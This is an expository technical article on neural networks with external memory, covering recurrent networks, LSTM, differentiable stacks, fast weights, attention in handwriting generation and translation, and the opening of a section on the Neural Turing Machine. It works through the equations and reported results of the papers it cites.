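# Neural networks with external memory: Neural Turing Machines, Memory Networks, their successors and their relation to attention

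## What it means for a network to learn an algorithm

A neural network with external memory is connected to a separate table of numbers that it can read, and in many designs also write, while it processes an input. An ordinary network stores the results of training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and has little room for new information afterwards. The table provides that room, much as working memory does for a computer's processor. Researchers tried versions of the idea in the early 1990s. Its modern form dates from 2014, when Graves, Wayne and Danihelka at Google DeepMind presented *Neural Turing Machines* and a group at Facebook introduced Memory Networks. Much of this work aimed to have a network learn an algorithm from data, meaning a procedure, such as copying a list or adding two long numbers, that gives the right answer whatever the size of the input. The weighted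 read at the centre of these systems is also the core operation of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Training here nearly always means gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much the error on some examples would change if that weight moved slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. These rates of change together form the gradient. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute them all at once, by working backwards from the error through every step of the calculation. It gives a usable signal only where the output responds smoothly to small changes, and much of the design of external memory follows from that requirement.

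### Recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The plain version, in nearly the notation of Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can accept a sequence of any length. But the hidden state stays the same size, perhaps 500 numbers, whether the sequence has ten items or ten thousand.

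To train such a network, one unrolls it into one copy per time step and passes the error backwards through all the copies. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analyse what goes wrong in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. The influence of an early state on a late error is a product with one factor for every step in between. Their simplest case has a single unit and no squashing function, so that $x_t = w^t x_0$. With $w = 0.9$, a change in the starting value shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size after 100 steps. With $w = 1.1$, it grows almost 14,000-fold. Shrinkage of this kind is called the vanishing gradient, and growth is called the exploding gradient. Pascanu and colleagues handled explosion by scaling a gradient down whenever its length passes a threshold. Vanishing is harder to fix, because hardly any long-range signal remains to scale up.

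Larger weights do not solve the vanishing gradient problem either. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) considers units that use the logistic sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1/4. Any weight below 4 therefore multiplies the error signal by a factor below 1 at each step. Larger weights push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. A higher learning rate does not help, because it scales the signals from recent and distant steps equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.

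The effect appears even when a network has to remember only one symbol. Hochreiter (1998), in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, used sequences that begin with x or y, continue through a fixed series of other symbols, and end with the same x or y, which the network has to predict. Real-time recurrent learning, a gradient method, succeeded in up to 78% of trials at a delay of 4 steps and in none at a delay of 10. At a delay of 100, backpropagation through the unrolled network failed in every trial, even after five million training sequences, while long short-term memory (LSTM) succeeded in every trial after about 5,000.

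The LSTM starts from a requirement that the factor at each step should equal exactly 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that this forces a unit with no squashing and a connection to itself of weight 1, so the unit simply keeps its value until something adds to it. On its own such a unit trains badly. The same incoming weight has to let one input in and keep later, irrelevant inputs out, and training pulls it in both directions. The outgoing weight has a matching conflict between releasing the stored value and withholding it. Gates resolve both conflicts:

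$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot z_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

The cell $c_t$ holds the stored value and $z_t$ is the new candidate. The input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from its current input and previous state. When $i_t$ is near 0, the candidate barely changes the cell, and when $o_t$ is near 0, the stored value barely affects the output. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's networks bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

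Later versions add a forget gate $f_t$ and replace $c_{t-1}$ with $f_t \cdot c_{t-1}$, which lets the cell clear itself. But the signal can then shrink again over time. For example, a forget gate of 0.99 leaves about 37% of it after 100 steps. The LSTM therefore greatly reduces the vanishing gradient problem but does not eliminate it.

### How much a fixed-size state can hold

The LSTM addresses how long a network must remember something, but copying a list also depends on how much it must remember. In a common form of the copying test, a network reads some symbols, waits, and then reproduces them in order. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual setting as ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 30 bits, and notes that even shallow recurrent networks manage it across delays of 1,000 steps or more. Those 30 bits would fit in a single 32-bit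 number, and longer lists are harder to copy.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the limit by counting. Once the network has read the last item, its state alone determines everything it goes on to output. A state of $B$ bits has $2^B$ possible configurations, and each configuration leads to one output list. But an alphabet of $D$ symbols gives $D^L$ different lists of length $L$. For lists drawn at random, the chance of a perfect copy is therefore at most

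$$\frac{2^B}{D^L}$$

If a network's state holds 1,000 bits and each of the 26 letters of the alphabet takes 4.7 bits, lists of up to 212 letters could fit. At 213 letters the network can copy at most 44% of lists correctly, and at 220 letters fewer than one in ten billion. More training or more weights cannot raise these limits, because they depend only on the size of the state.

This is consistent with a 1995 result, which Graves and colleagues mention, that recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The proof allows a hidden unit to store a number with unlimited digits, whereas Jelassi and colleagues assume finitely many states, as on any real computer.

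It is less clear when this limit starts to matter in practice. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. Trained networks appear to use their state less fully. Collins and colleagues, who tuned each network with hundreds to thousands of training runs, found that all common types of recurrent network store roughly one real number from their input per hidden unit, and that LSTMs store no more than plain networks. They also concluded that this capacity rarely limits performance on practical tasks. That seems fair for language modelling, where a rough summary of the past helps a lot, but copying a sequence exactly requires keeping every token.

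An LSTM could handle longer lists with a wider hidden state, but its number of weights grows with the square of the number of hidden units, as Graves and colleagues point out. A memory table can gain rows without adding any weights to the network. A table of fixed size also has a limit, but the same trained procedure can, at least in principle, run on a larger one.

### Reading a table with a softmax

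The rows of the table are memory slots. Suppose that slot $i$ has a key $k_i$, the vector that the model compares with its search, and a value $v_i$, the vector that the slot returns. The controller, which is the network that operates the memory, emits a query $q$. The model then scores each slot by the dot product of query and key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so a key that points in the same direction as the query scores high. A function known as the softmax turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ into weights:

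$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1, and a lead of one point in score makes a weight about 2.7 times as large. The soft read is the average of the values under these weights:

$$r = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

*An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020) traces the form of attention back to a statistical method that Nadaraya and Watson introduced in 1964. The method predicts the outcome for a new case by averaging the outcomes of known cases, weighted by how similar each one is to the new case. The new case is the query, the known cases are the keys and their outcomes are the values. Neural networks can also learn the measure of similarity.

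As an example, take the query (1, 1) and three slots whose values are single numbers.

| Slot | Key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.89 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 30 | 2.70 |

The read returns about 14.2, a value that no slot contains. This blending is the main drawback of a soft read when a task needs exact recall. As the scores spread apart, more of the weight goes to the best-scoring slot. With the query (5, 5), the scores become 10, 5 and 0, slot 1 receives a weight of 0.993, and the read returns 10.07. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the limiting case, in which the scores are divided by a number called the temperature and the temperature falls towards zero. All the weight then goes to the best-scoring slot,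 or is split evenly among the best ones if they tie.

A simpler method, called hard access, returns only the value of the highest-scoring slot, which is exactly 10 in the example. This causes a problem in training. Suppose the right answer was 20, so the model should have chosen slot 2. If the score of slot 2 rises from 1 to 1.01, hard access still returns 10. The output stays at 10 until slot 2 overtakes slot 1, then jumps to 20. Its rate of change is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so backpropagation gives no correction to the query or the keys. With the soft read, the same rise in the score of slot 2 raises the result by 0.014, and a rise of 0.01 in the score of slot 1 lowers it by 0.028. Every slot gets a correction of definite size and direction, even one with a small weight.

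Hard access can still be trained. *Survey on the attention based RNN model and its applications in computer vision* (2016) explains the most common method, the REINFORCE rule from reinforcement learning. The model picks a slot at random according to its weights, receives a reward if the final answer is right, and adjusts the weights to make rewarded choices more likely. These adjustments go in the right direction on average, but individual ones can vary widely, so learning tends to be slow and unstable. Soft reads, however, require the model to compute a weight for every slot at every read, which takes a lot of computation when the table is large.

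### Telling a procedure from memorised cases

A network that copies unseen lists of twenty eight-bit vectors without error must have learned something more general than its training lists, because there are $2^{160}$ such lists, far too many to store. The procedure it learned may still have the training length built in. For example, a network could reserve part of its hidden state for each of positions 1 to 20 and have nowhere to put item 21. Such a network would pass any test on lists of up to twenty items.

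In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) suspected that networks usually failed to learn programs because they came to depend on features of the training examples, such as length, that have nothing to do with the program. The standard test is therefore length generalisation, in which a network is trained on short inputs and tested on longer ones. Graves and colleagues, for example, asked whether a network trained to copy lists of up to 20 items could copy a list of 100.

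Recurrent networks tend to do badly at copying strings longer than those they were trained on. Jelassi and colleagues trained an LSTM and Mamba, a more recent design that also has a fixed-size state, on strings of up to 50 tokens until both copied them perfectly. Their accuracy fell to zero almost immediately as the strings got longer. A single wrong letter counted as failure, so the decline may have been more gradual than it looks. Limited capacity was probably not the cause. A thousand letters take about 4,700 bits, which would fit in 150 numbers of 32 bits each, and the LSTM had some 40 million weights.

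Whether a network can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on depends on what gets longer. Pascanu and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network to report the order in which two symbols had appeared in a long stream of others. With their remedies for vanishing and exploding gradients, it learned from sequences of 50 to 200 steps and then handled sequences twice as long. The network has to remember only two symbols however long the stream is, so a longer input only requires it to remember them for longer. In a copying task, a longer list also requires the network to store more.

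A model that passes the test at one length may still fail at a longer one. Cai and colleagues use the term "perfect generalisation" only for a model that gives the right answer on every input, which no finite set of trials can establish. Training on gradually harder examples is a common way to improve results, but they noted that models trained this way still failed beyond some level of difficulty.

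### What the training data contain

The less help a network had in training, the more it has achieved by passing a length test. Training is most demanding when it supplies only inputs and correct outputs. Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine this way, giving it lists and their copies but no indication of where to store an item or when to fetch it. *Neural Programmer* (2015) describes a model that answers questions about tables and learns from the question, the table and the answer, so people don't have to write out the correct program for every example. The model then has to learn every intermediate step using only the gradient from the final answer.

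A middle course is to label the supporting facts, the stored items that bear on the answer. In one short story that Facebook researchers used, Sam picks up an apple in the kitchen, walks into the bedroom and drops it, and the question is where the apple is. The labels mark the sentences about the bedroom and the dropping as the ones to retrieve. Each retrieval then has its own right answer, so training doesn't need to pass a gradient through a hard choice. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the hard choice with a softmax and trained on the answers alone. Labels seem to have helped most when data were scarce. With 1,000 training questions for each of 20 types of task, the 2015 model answered 12.6% of test questions wrongly, against 6.7% for the earlier model that had the labels. With 10,000 questions per type, the figures were 4.2% and 3.2%.

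An execution trace is the most detailed form of supervision because it records every step of the procedure. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network to add numbers on a scratch pad with separate rows for the two inputs, the carried digits and the result. For 96 + 125, the trace begins by writing 1 in the result row, moving the carry pointer one column left and writing a 1 there, then shifting all the pointers left for the next column. At each point the network only has to predict the next action. Reed and de Freitas preferred a few detailed examples to many less detailed ones. But someone must already know the algorithm to produce the traces, so the network learns to carry out a known procedure rather than find one. In 2017 Cai and colleagues knew of no other neural model for learning programs that trained on traces; nearly all the others used input-output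 pairs.

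## Memory and attention in recurrent networks, 1990 to September 2014

Training on execution traces is older than the neural programmers of 2015. In 1989 Ronald Williams and David Zipser trained a recurrent network to act as the control unit of a Turing machine that checks whether brackets balance. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a control unit with a fixed number of states that reads and writes symbols, one cell at a time, on a tape of unlimited length. According to *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993), the training data gave the right action for each tape symbol, so the network reproduced a machine whose behaviour Williams and Zipser already knew.

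Over the following 25 years, researchers looked for kinds of memory that a network could learn to use from examples alone. They tried storing more in the network's own state, attaching a stack, and changing connection weights from moment to moment. By September 2014 they had also developed attention, a weighted search over the input.

### A Turing machine inside a recurrent network

In a 1992 conference paper, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, though people usually cite a 1995 publication for the proof. In their plain recurrent network, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units' previous values and the current input, then applies a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns lower numbers into 0 and turns higher ones into 1. All the weights are rational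 numbers, and the network calculates with them exactly.

They proved that for every function a Turing machine can compute, some network of this kind computes it too. If the machine takes $T$ steps, the network takes about $4T$, plus a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. A network of 1,058 units is enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine as a program.

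The proof keeps the whole tape in the values of two units. Cut the tape at the position where the machine is reading, and the two halves behave like stacks, which are lists where one can add, remove or inspect only the top item. When the machine moves along the tape, a symbol passes from one stack to the other. Siegelmann and Sontag write each stack as a number between 0 and 1 in base 4, with the top symbol first after the point. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1 and a stored 1 becomes the digit 3. A stack with 1 on top, then 0, then 1 is therefore

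$$q = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} = \frac{55}{64}$$

The stack operations are then simple arithmetic, where $b$ is the symbol that the network adds or removes:

$$\text{push: } q \to \frac{q}{4} + \frac{b}{2} + \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{pop: } q \to 4q - 2b - 1, \qquad \text{read: } \sigma(4q - 2)$$

Pushing a 0 onto the example gives 119/256. Reading the top symbol then gives σ(−0.14) = 0, which is correct, and popping it restores 55/64. In base 4, a stack with 0 on top is always below 1/2 and a stack with 1 on top is at least 3/4, and this gap lets σ distinguish them. In ordinary binary the two cases can be arbitrarily close. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack had conjectured that a universal network must multiply the values of its units together, but Siegelmann and Sontag needed only weighted sums, using large negative inputs to switch operations off.

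The theorem depends on two assumptions that real networks do not meet. The first is unlimited precision. Every push adds two binary digits to $q$, so an ordinary 64-bit number, which keeps 53 binary digits, runs out after about 26 symbols. The second is unlimited time. The simulation may take any number of steps, whereas a recurrent network in practice takes one step per input symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* notes that without these two assumptions, networks with simple on-off units recognise only regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check.

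Restricting the weights to fractions keeps the network from having an infinite amount of information built into it. Arbitrary real weights would allow this, because a real number can have infinitely many digits with no pattern. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that a network with such weights could even solve the halting problem, that is, decide whether a given program will ever stop, which no Turing machine can do.

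Siegelmann and Sontag set the weights by construction, so none of this shows that training would find such a network, and there are good reasons to doubt that gradient descent would. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* argues that a slight change to any weight would garble the encoded tape. The correct settings would then lie in steep, narrow valleys of the error, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. Sun and colleagues had raised a related problem in 1993. The number $q$ varies smoothly, but even a tiny correction to it can replace the stack symbols it stands for with different ones.

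Trained recurrent networks use their state in a simpler way. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) examines networks with limited precision and one step per symbol. An LSTM trained on strings with equal numbers of a's and b's, such as aaabbb, used particular cells as counters. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, did not learn such a counter, and under these limits it cannot count without bound. The difference is that an LSTM cell can keep adding to its value. A counter is still a much more limited form of memory than a Turing machine's tape.

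### A stack that gradients can pass through

Counting is enough to match one kind of bracket, but other patterns require a record of what came before and in what order. A pushdown automaton keeps this record on a stack, which it combines with a fixed number of states. Deterministic pushdown automata, which allow only one action in each situation, recognise the deterministic context-free languages, including nested brackets of several types.

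A network could in principle imitate the stack with its own hidden state, but Sun and colleagues point out that this would be wasteful. A stack of up to 10 symbols from a two-letter alphabet has 2,047 possible configurations, and the network would need a distinct internal state for each one. With a separate stack, the control unit can stay the same size however deep the stack becomes.

Giles, Sun and colleagues (1989), in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks and Grammatical Inference*, were the first in this group to connect a recurrent network to an external stack and train the two together by gradient descent. Das, Giles and Sun (1992), in *Learning Context-free Grammars*, explain the method and test it on several languages. At each step the network takes in its previous state, the current input symbol and a reading from the top of the stack. It produces a new state and an action, a number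 between −1 and 1. If the action is above 0.1, the network pushes that amount of the current symbol onto the stack. If it is below −0.1, the network pops an amount equal to the action's absolute value. Otherwise, it leaves the stack unchanged.

The stack therefore holds fractional quantities of symbols. Das and colleagues give this example:

| Step | Stack, from the top down |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 of a, 0.5 of b, 0.8 of c |
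| Push with action 0.6 while the input is c | 0.6 of c, 0.4 of a, 0.5 of b, 0.8 of c |
| Pop with action −0.9 | 0.1 of a, 0.5 of b, 0.8 of c |

The pop removes all of the new c and 0.3 of the a. A reading always covers a depth of 1.0, so after the last step the network reads 0.1 of a, 0.5 of b and 0.4 of c.

Reading to a fixed depth keeps the system differentiable. If a reading returned only the topmost symbol, an action of −0.9 might remove the last of an a and expose the b beneath it, while an action of −0.899 would leave 0.001 of the a on top. That difference of 0.001 would switch the reading from one symbol to the other. When the reading covers a depth of 1.0, the same difference changes it by only 0.001, so training can use an error at the end of a string to make a useful correction.

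The gradient was still only an approximation, because the contents of the stack depend on every earlier push and pop, and Das and colleagues found no simple exact formula for that dependence. They counted only the latest action. Pushing slightly more adds to the symbol at the top of the reading and takes the same amount away from the symbol at the bottom. They expected this approximation to be accurate once the actions were close to 1 or −1, which happens only late in training.

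For training, the network received strings with a label at the end, legal or illegal, and no instructions about the stack. Let $S$ be the value of the output unit after the last symbol and $L$ the total quantity left on the stack. For a legal string the error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - S)^2 + L^2\right]$$

so the output should be 1 and the stack should be empty. For an illegal string the error is $S - L$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so either a low output or a leftover stack will do. Training began with strings of one symbol and moved on to longer ones, usually stopping at ten.

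Das and colleagues also gave the network hints. A teacher who knew something about the grammar marked the point at which an illegal string could no longer become legal. In a language where all the a's come before all the b's, for example, that point is the first a after a b. Processing stopped there, and the network learned to switch on a "dead state" unit.

The best results generally came from third-order networks. In these, each weight applies to the product of a state unit, an input unit and a stack-reading unit. One weight can then act as one rule, such as "in this state, with this symbol coming in and that one on top of the stack, pop". For these networks, Das and colleagues report the following errors on all strings of up to 15 symbols:

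| Language | A legal string | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | (()()) | 0% | 0% |
| $a^n b^n$ | aaabbb | 0% | 1.03% |
| $a^{n+m} b^n c^m$ | aaabbc | 0% | Training failed |
| $a^n b^n c\, b^m a^m$ | aabbcba | 3.98% | Training failed |

A small error percentage can still be a poor result here. With two letters there are 65,534 strings of up to 15 symbols, and only seven of them have the form $a^n b^n$. A network that rejected everything would have an error of about 0.01% on that language, so 1.03% is a poor score and the zeros are the results that matter. Training on $a^{n+m} b^n c^m$ succeeded with hints and failed without them, but the hints were a way for the teacher to supply part of the grammar.

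The stack did better on length generalisation. Sun and colleagues trained a network on 50 bracket strings of at most eight symbols, and it correctly classified every string of up to 20 symbols. It began to fail on longer strings because small inaccuracies in the fractional quantities added up. They then rounded the network's state values to five levels and its actions to push, pop or nothing, which produced an ordinary pushdown automaton. This automaton correctly classified the strings of 50 to 100 symbols that the network had got wrong. They also extracted correct automata for $1^n0^n$ and a palindrome language, although palindromes needed a modified network.

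The jump from 8 symbols to 100 is much bigger than most later networks managed. However, the researchers built much of the procedure into the design. They provided the push and pop operations, allowed the network to push only the current input symbol, and added the rounding after training. All the grammars were small, and Das and colleagues expected larger ones to be much harder. In 2015 other groups proposed new kinds of trainable stack.

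One of their side results shows that a network with an external memory may not use it. On parity, the task of telling whether a symbol has appeared an odd or even number of times, the network learned the answer with its internal states, without using the stack. Parity requires only two states, so the stack wasn't needed.

### Memory in the connections

A network can also store short-term information in its connection weights, which far outnumber its units. A hundred units can have up to 10,000 connections. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a trainable version of this idea in Munich in 1991 and 1992. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* describes two feedforward networks, which have no loops to carry a state from one step to the next. The first has ordinary weights that change only through training. At each time step it changes the weights of the second, and these "fast weights" are the memory.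 Schmidhuber hoped this would be more efficient, since a single weight might hold an item that would otherwise take up a whole unit. He tested the method in two experiments in which how long information had to be stored was not known in advance.

Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections*, write the idea in a compact modern form:

$$[k_t, v_t] = A x_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = \sigma(W_t x_t)$$

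The matrix $A$ of slow, trained weights turns the input $x_t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The system multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key and adds the resulting matrix, the outer product $v_t k_t^\top$, to the fast weights $W$. The symbol σ stands for any squashing function. Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can train $A$ to produce useful keys and values.

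To see why this counts as a memory, start with $W$ at zero, store several pairs, and then multiply $W$ by a query $q$:

$$W q = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

The result is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. This is the soft read without the softmax. The same sum reappeared decades later in transformers, where it is called linear attention.

Without the softmax, stored items can interfere with each other. Suppose the memory stores 10 under the key (1, 0) and 20 under the key (0, 1). The fast weights are then (10, 20), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly 10. If the memory then stores 30 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the weights become (28, 44), and the same query returns 28 because the new key partly overlaps with the old one. Recall is exact only while the keys are at right angles to each other, and vectors with $d$ entries allow at most $d$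 such keys. A table of slots can gain a row for each new item, whereas the fast weights stay the same size.

John Hopfield's 1982 network also stores memories in its connections, and it retrieves them by content, using a partial description instead of an address. Each unit has the value 1 or −1. The weight between two units is the product of their values in a pattern, summed over all stored patterns. To update, each unit adds up its weighted inputs from the others and takes the sign of the sum. If the network stores only the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) and starts from the damaged copy (1, −1, 1, 1), the fourth unit receives −3 and switches to −1 while the others stay the same, which recovers the pattern.

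In Hopfield's network, the weight between any two units is the same in both directions, which guarantees that the network settles if the units update one at a time. Recurrent networks in general need not settle, and Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every network of their kind and every starting state, whether it will ever reach a resting point. A formula sets the weights in Hopfield's network, so the network does not learn to choose what to store. Later versions store far more patterns, and one of them has an update rule that matches transformer attention.

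### A window that slides along the text

Modern attention came out of the practical problem of aligning two sequences of different lengths. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), a year before the Neural Turing Machine, Alex Graves trained a network of LSTM layers to produce handwriting for a given text. The data came from 221 people writing on a whiteboard that recorded the position of the pen. The network generates one small pen movement at a time, and a letter takes more than 25 movements on average and a line about 700. Because letter size and writing speed vary, it is impossible to know in advance which movements belong to which letter.

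Graves's network has a soft window onto the text. At each step, the letter at position $u$ receives the weight

$$\phi_u = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, e^{-\beta_k (u - \kappa_k)^2}$$

and the network receives the weighted sum of the letters,

$$w = \sum_{u} \phi_u\, c_u$$

where $c_u$ is a vector with a 1 in the place for that letter and 0 everywhere else. Each term of the first sum is a bell-shaped curve over the text, and Graves used ten of them. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ set the height, the narrowness and the centre of each curve, and the network outputs all three afresh at every step.

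For the word "under", a single curve with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and its centre at 3.2 gives the letter d, in position 3, a weight of 0.96, e a weight of 0.53 and n a weight of 0.24. The network is mostly writing a d and already receives some information about the e that comes next. Graves saw the window spread out like this at the boundaries between letters.

If $\kappa_t$ is the centre of one curve at step $t$, it moves according to

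$$\kappa_t = \kappa_{t-1} + \exp(\hat{\kappa}_t)$$

where $\hat{\kappa}_t$ is a raw output of the network. An exponential is always positive, so the window can only slide forwards. What the network learns is how far to move at each step, and Graves found this essential for lining up the text with the pen. This is location-based addressing, in which a model chooses slots by their position and ignores what they contain. It suits handwriting because people write letters in order. The window also provides a way to stop: generation ends once the position just past the last letter has more weight than any letter.

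With the text available through the window, the squared error in predicting the next pen position was 44% lower than that of the best network without text. Some improvement was inevitable, since the network without text did not know what it was supposed to write. The generated samples are better evidence of how well the window worked. Graves reports that in informal blind tests during talks, people could not distinguish at least some of them from real handwriting. The network also dropped or garbled letters, more often in unusual words, which Graves took as a sign that it sometimes lost its place in the text.

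### Attention in machine translation

Machine translation could not use a window that only moves forwards, because languages order their words differently. The neural translation systems of early 2014 had no window. They used one recurrent network, the encoder, to compress the source sentence into a single vector of fixed size, and a second, the decoder, to produce the translation from that vector.

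In September 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* addressed a suspected bottleneck in encoder-decoder translation models, the single fixed-length vector used to represent the whole source sentence. Earlier work by Cho and others had shown that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer. The new model kept a vector for every source word and let the decoder search through them each time it produced a word.

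The encoder uses two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards. For the word at position $j$, it joins their hidden states into one vector $h_j$ of 2,000 numbers, which Bahdanau and colleagues call an annotation. An annotation reflects the whole sentence, but mostly the words near position $j$, because recurrent networks represent recent input best.

The decoder then produces the translation one word at a time. Its state just before output word $i$ is $s_{i-1}$. First it calculates an alignment score for every source word:

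$$e_{ij} = v \cdot \tanh(U h_j + W s_{i-1})$$

This is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and $v$, $U$ and $W$ are weights that it learns. The score is high when source position $j$ is relevant to the next output word. A softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, and a soft read of the annotations gives the context vector $c_i$:

$$c_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Finally, the decoder computes its new state $s_i$ from the old state, the previous output word and the context vector, and uses these to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It then repeats the process with the new state, so each output word gets its own context vector.

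In the terms of a memory table, the annotations are the slots, the decoder state is the query, and each annotation acts as both key and value. The only difference from the soft read with dot products is how the model scores a slot. Choosing slots by their contents is called content-based addressing, and the weights can jump to any position in the sentence. Because every step is differentiable, the error in the translated words trains the scoring network together with the rest of the model, without labels showing which French word corresponds to which English one.

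Bahdanau and colleagues tested the system on translation from English to French, with 348 million words of training text. They trained each model once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50, then translated 3,003 new sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

| Model | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, sentences with no unknown words |
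|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained for longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses, a conventional phrase-based system | | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added 7.6 points for the models trained on shorter sentences and 8.9 for those trained on longer ones. Moses still scored higher on the full test set. The neural models' vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, and on sentences containing only those words, the best model with attention scored slightly higher than Moses. Moses also had the advantage of an extra 418 million words of single-language text.

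Some of the gain may come from a larger encoder rather than from attention. The model with attention had a two-directional encoder with 1,000 units in each direction, while the model without it had one encoder of 1,000 units. Training time does not explain the gain, because the two 50-word models trained for about the same number of hours, and in that time the model with attention made only 2.2 passes through the data, against 4.5 for the other.

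The effect of sentence length is stronger evidence, because the bottleneck explanation predicts it. Without attention, BLEU dropped steeply as sentences got longer. The attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. The attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words also beat the model without attention trained on sentences of up to 50.

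In one test sentence, a doctor may admit a patient to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The model without attention translated the first part well but ended with French words that mean "based on his state of health". The model with attention translated the whole sentence correctly.

Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights to show which source words contributed most to each output word. English and French word order is mostly similar, so most of the weight lay along the diagonal. French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", and there the weights skipped ahead to "Area" for *zone* and then moved back one word at a time. Spreading weight over several words also helped. The French for "the" in "the man" depends on the next word, because *homme* requires *l'* and not *le*. The weights covered both English words, and the model correctly produced *l'*.

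Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described Graves's handwriting model as similar to theirs. They wrote that the main difference was that its attention could only move forward through the input, which they considered a severe limitation for translation. Their own method computes a score for every pair of source and output words, or 1,600 scores for a 40-word sentence with a 40-word translation. They considered this acceptable for translation because most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit the method on other tasks.

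This table of annotations grows with the input, whereas a hidden state has a fixed capacity. But the encoder fills the table before the decoder produces its first word, and the decoder can only read it. It can store intermediate results only in its own hidden state. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka's Neural Turing Machine, which appeared the following month, could also write to its table.

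## The Neural Turing Machine, October 2014

A Neural Turing Machine (NTM) is a neural network that reads from and writes to a table of numbers at every time step. Graves and colleagues reasoned that computer programs depend on elementary operations such as arithmetic, on branching, and on memory that can change as the program runs. They thought machine learning had largely neglected branching and memory. They also took inspiration from human working memory, which lets people hold a few items in mind for a short time and apply rules to them.

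In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not assign a particular item to a particular role, as a reader does in making Mary the subject of "Mary spoke to John". They also argued that networks with fixed-length inputs could not match people's ability to handle structures of any length. An external memory offers an answer to both objections, because a network can put any item into any slot and go through the slots one by one until the input ends.

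Graves and colleagues name the handwriting window and the attention of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio among their precursors, along with the 1992 stack network of Das, Giles and Sun. The NTM can move along its slots, as the handwriting window moves along a text, and search them by content, as the translation model does. Its heads are named after the head of a Turing machine, but they act on all the slots at once, to different degrees, so gradients can pass through every read and write.

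### Reading, erasing and adding

The controller is either a feedforward network or an LSTM. At each step it takes in the current input and whatever the heads read one step earlier, and it emits an output and the settings for its heads. Each head turns its settings into a weight $w_t(i)$ for every slot $i$. A read head then returns

$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

where $M_t(i)$ is the vector in slot $i$ at step $t$. This is an ordinary soft read in which the contents of a slot serve as both key and value.

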